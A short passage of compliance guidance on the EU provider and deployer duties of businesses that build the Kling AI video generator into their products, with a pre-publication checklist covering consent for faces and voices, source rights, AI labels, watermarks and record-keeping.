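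If you build Kling into a product and sell it under your own name, you may count as the provider of an AI system in the EU and have to make sure that its videos carry a hidden mark. Mishcon de Reya notes that one company can be both provider and deployer, so if you also publish videos from your product, you may have both sets of duties.

### Checklist before publishing

1. Compare the clip with Kling's current guidelines and the platform's own rules.
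2. Collect written permission for each recognisable face and voice, including permission to upload them to Kling.
3. List the source of every reference image, video and sound, and replace any that you have no right to use.
4. Ask someone outside the project whether the clip reminds them of a film, brand or real person.
5. Confirm that your contract allows the planned commercial use.
6. Add the visible AI label that applies in each country, and fill in the declaration on the site where you publish.
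7. Check the exported file for hidden marks that the original had.
8. Store the original file with its prompt, task identifier, model version and permissions.
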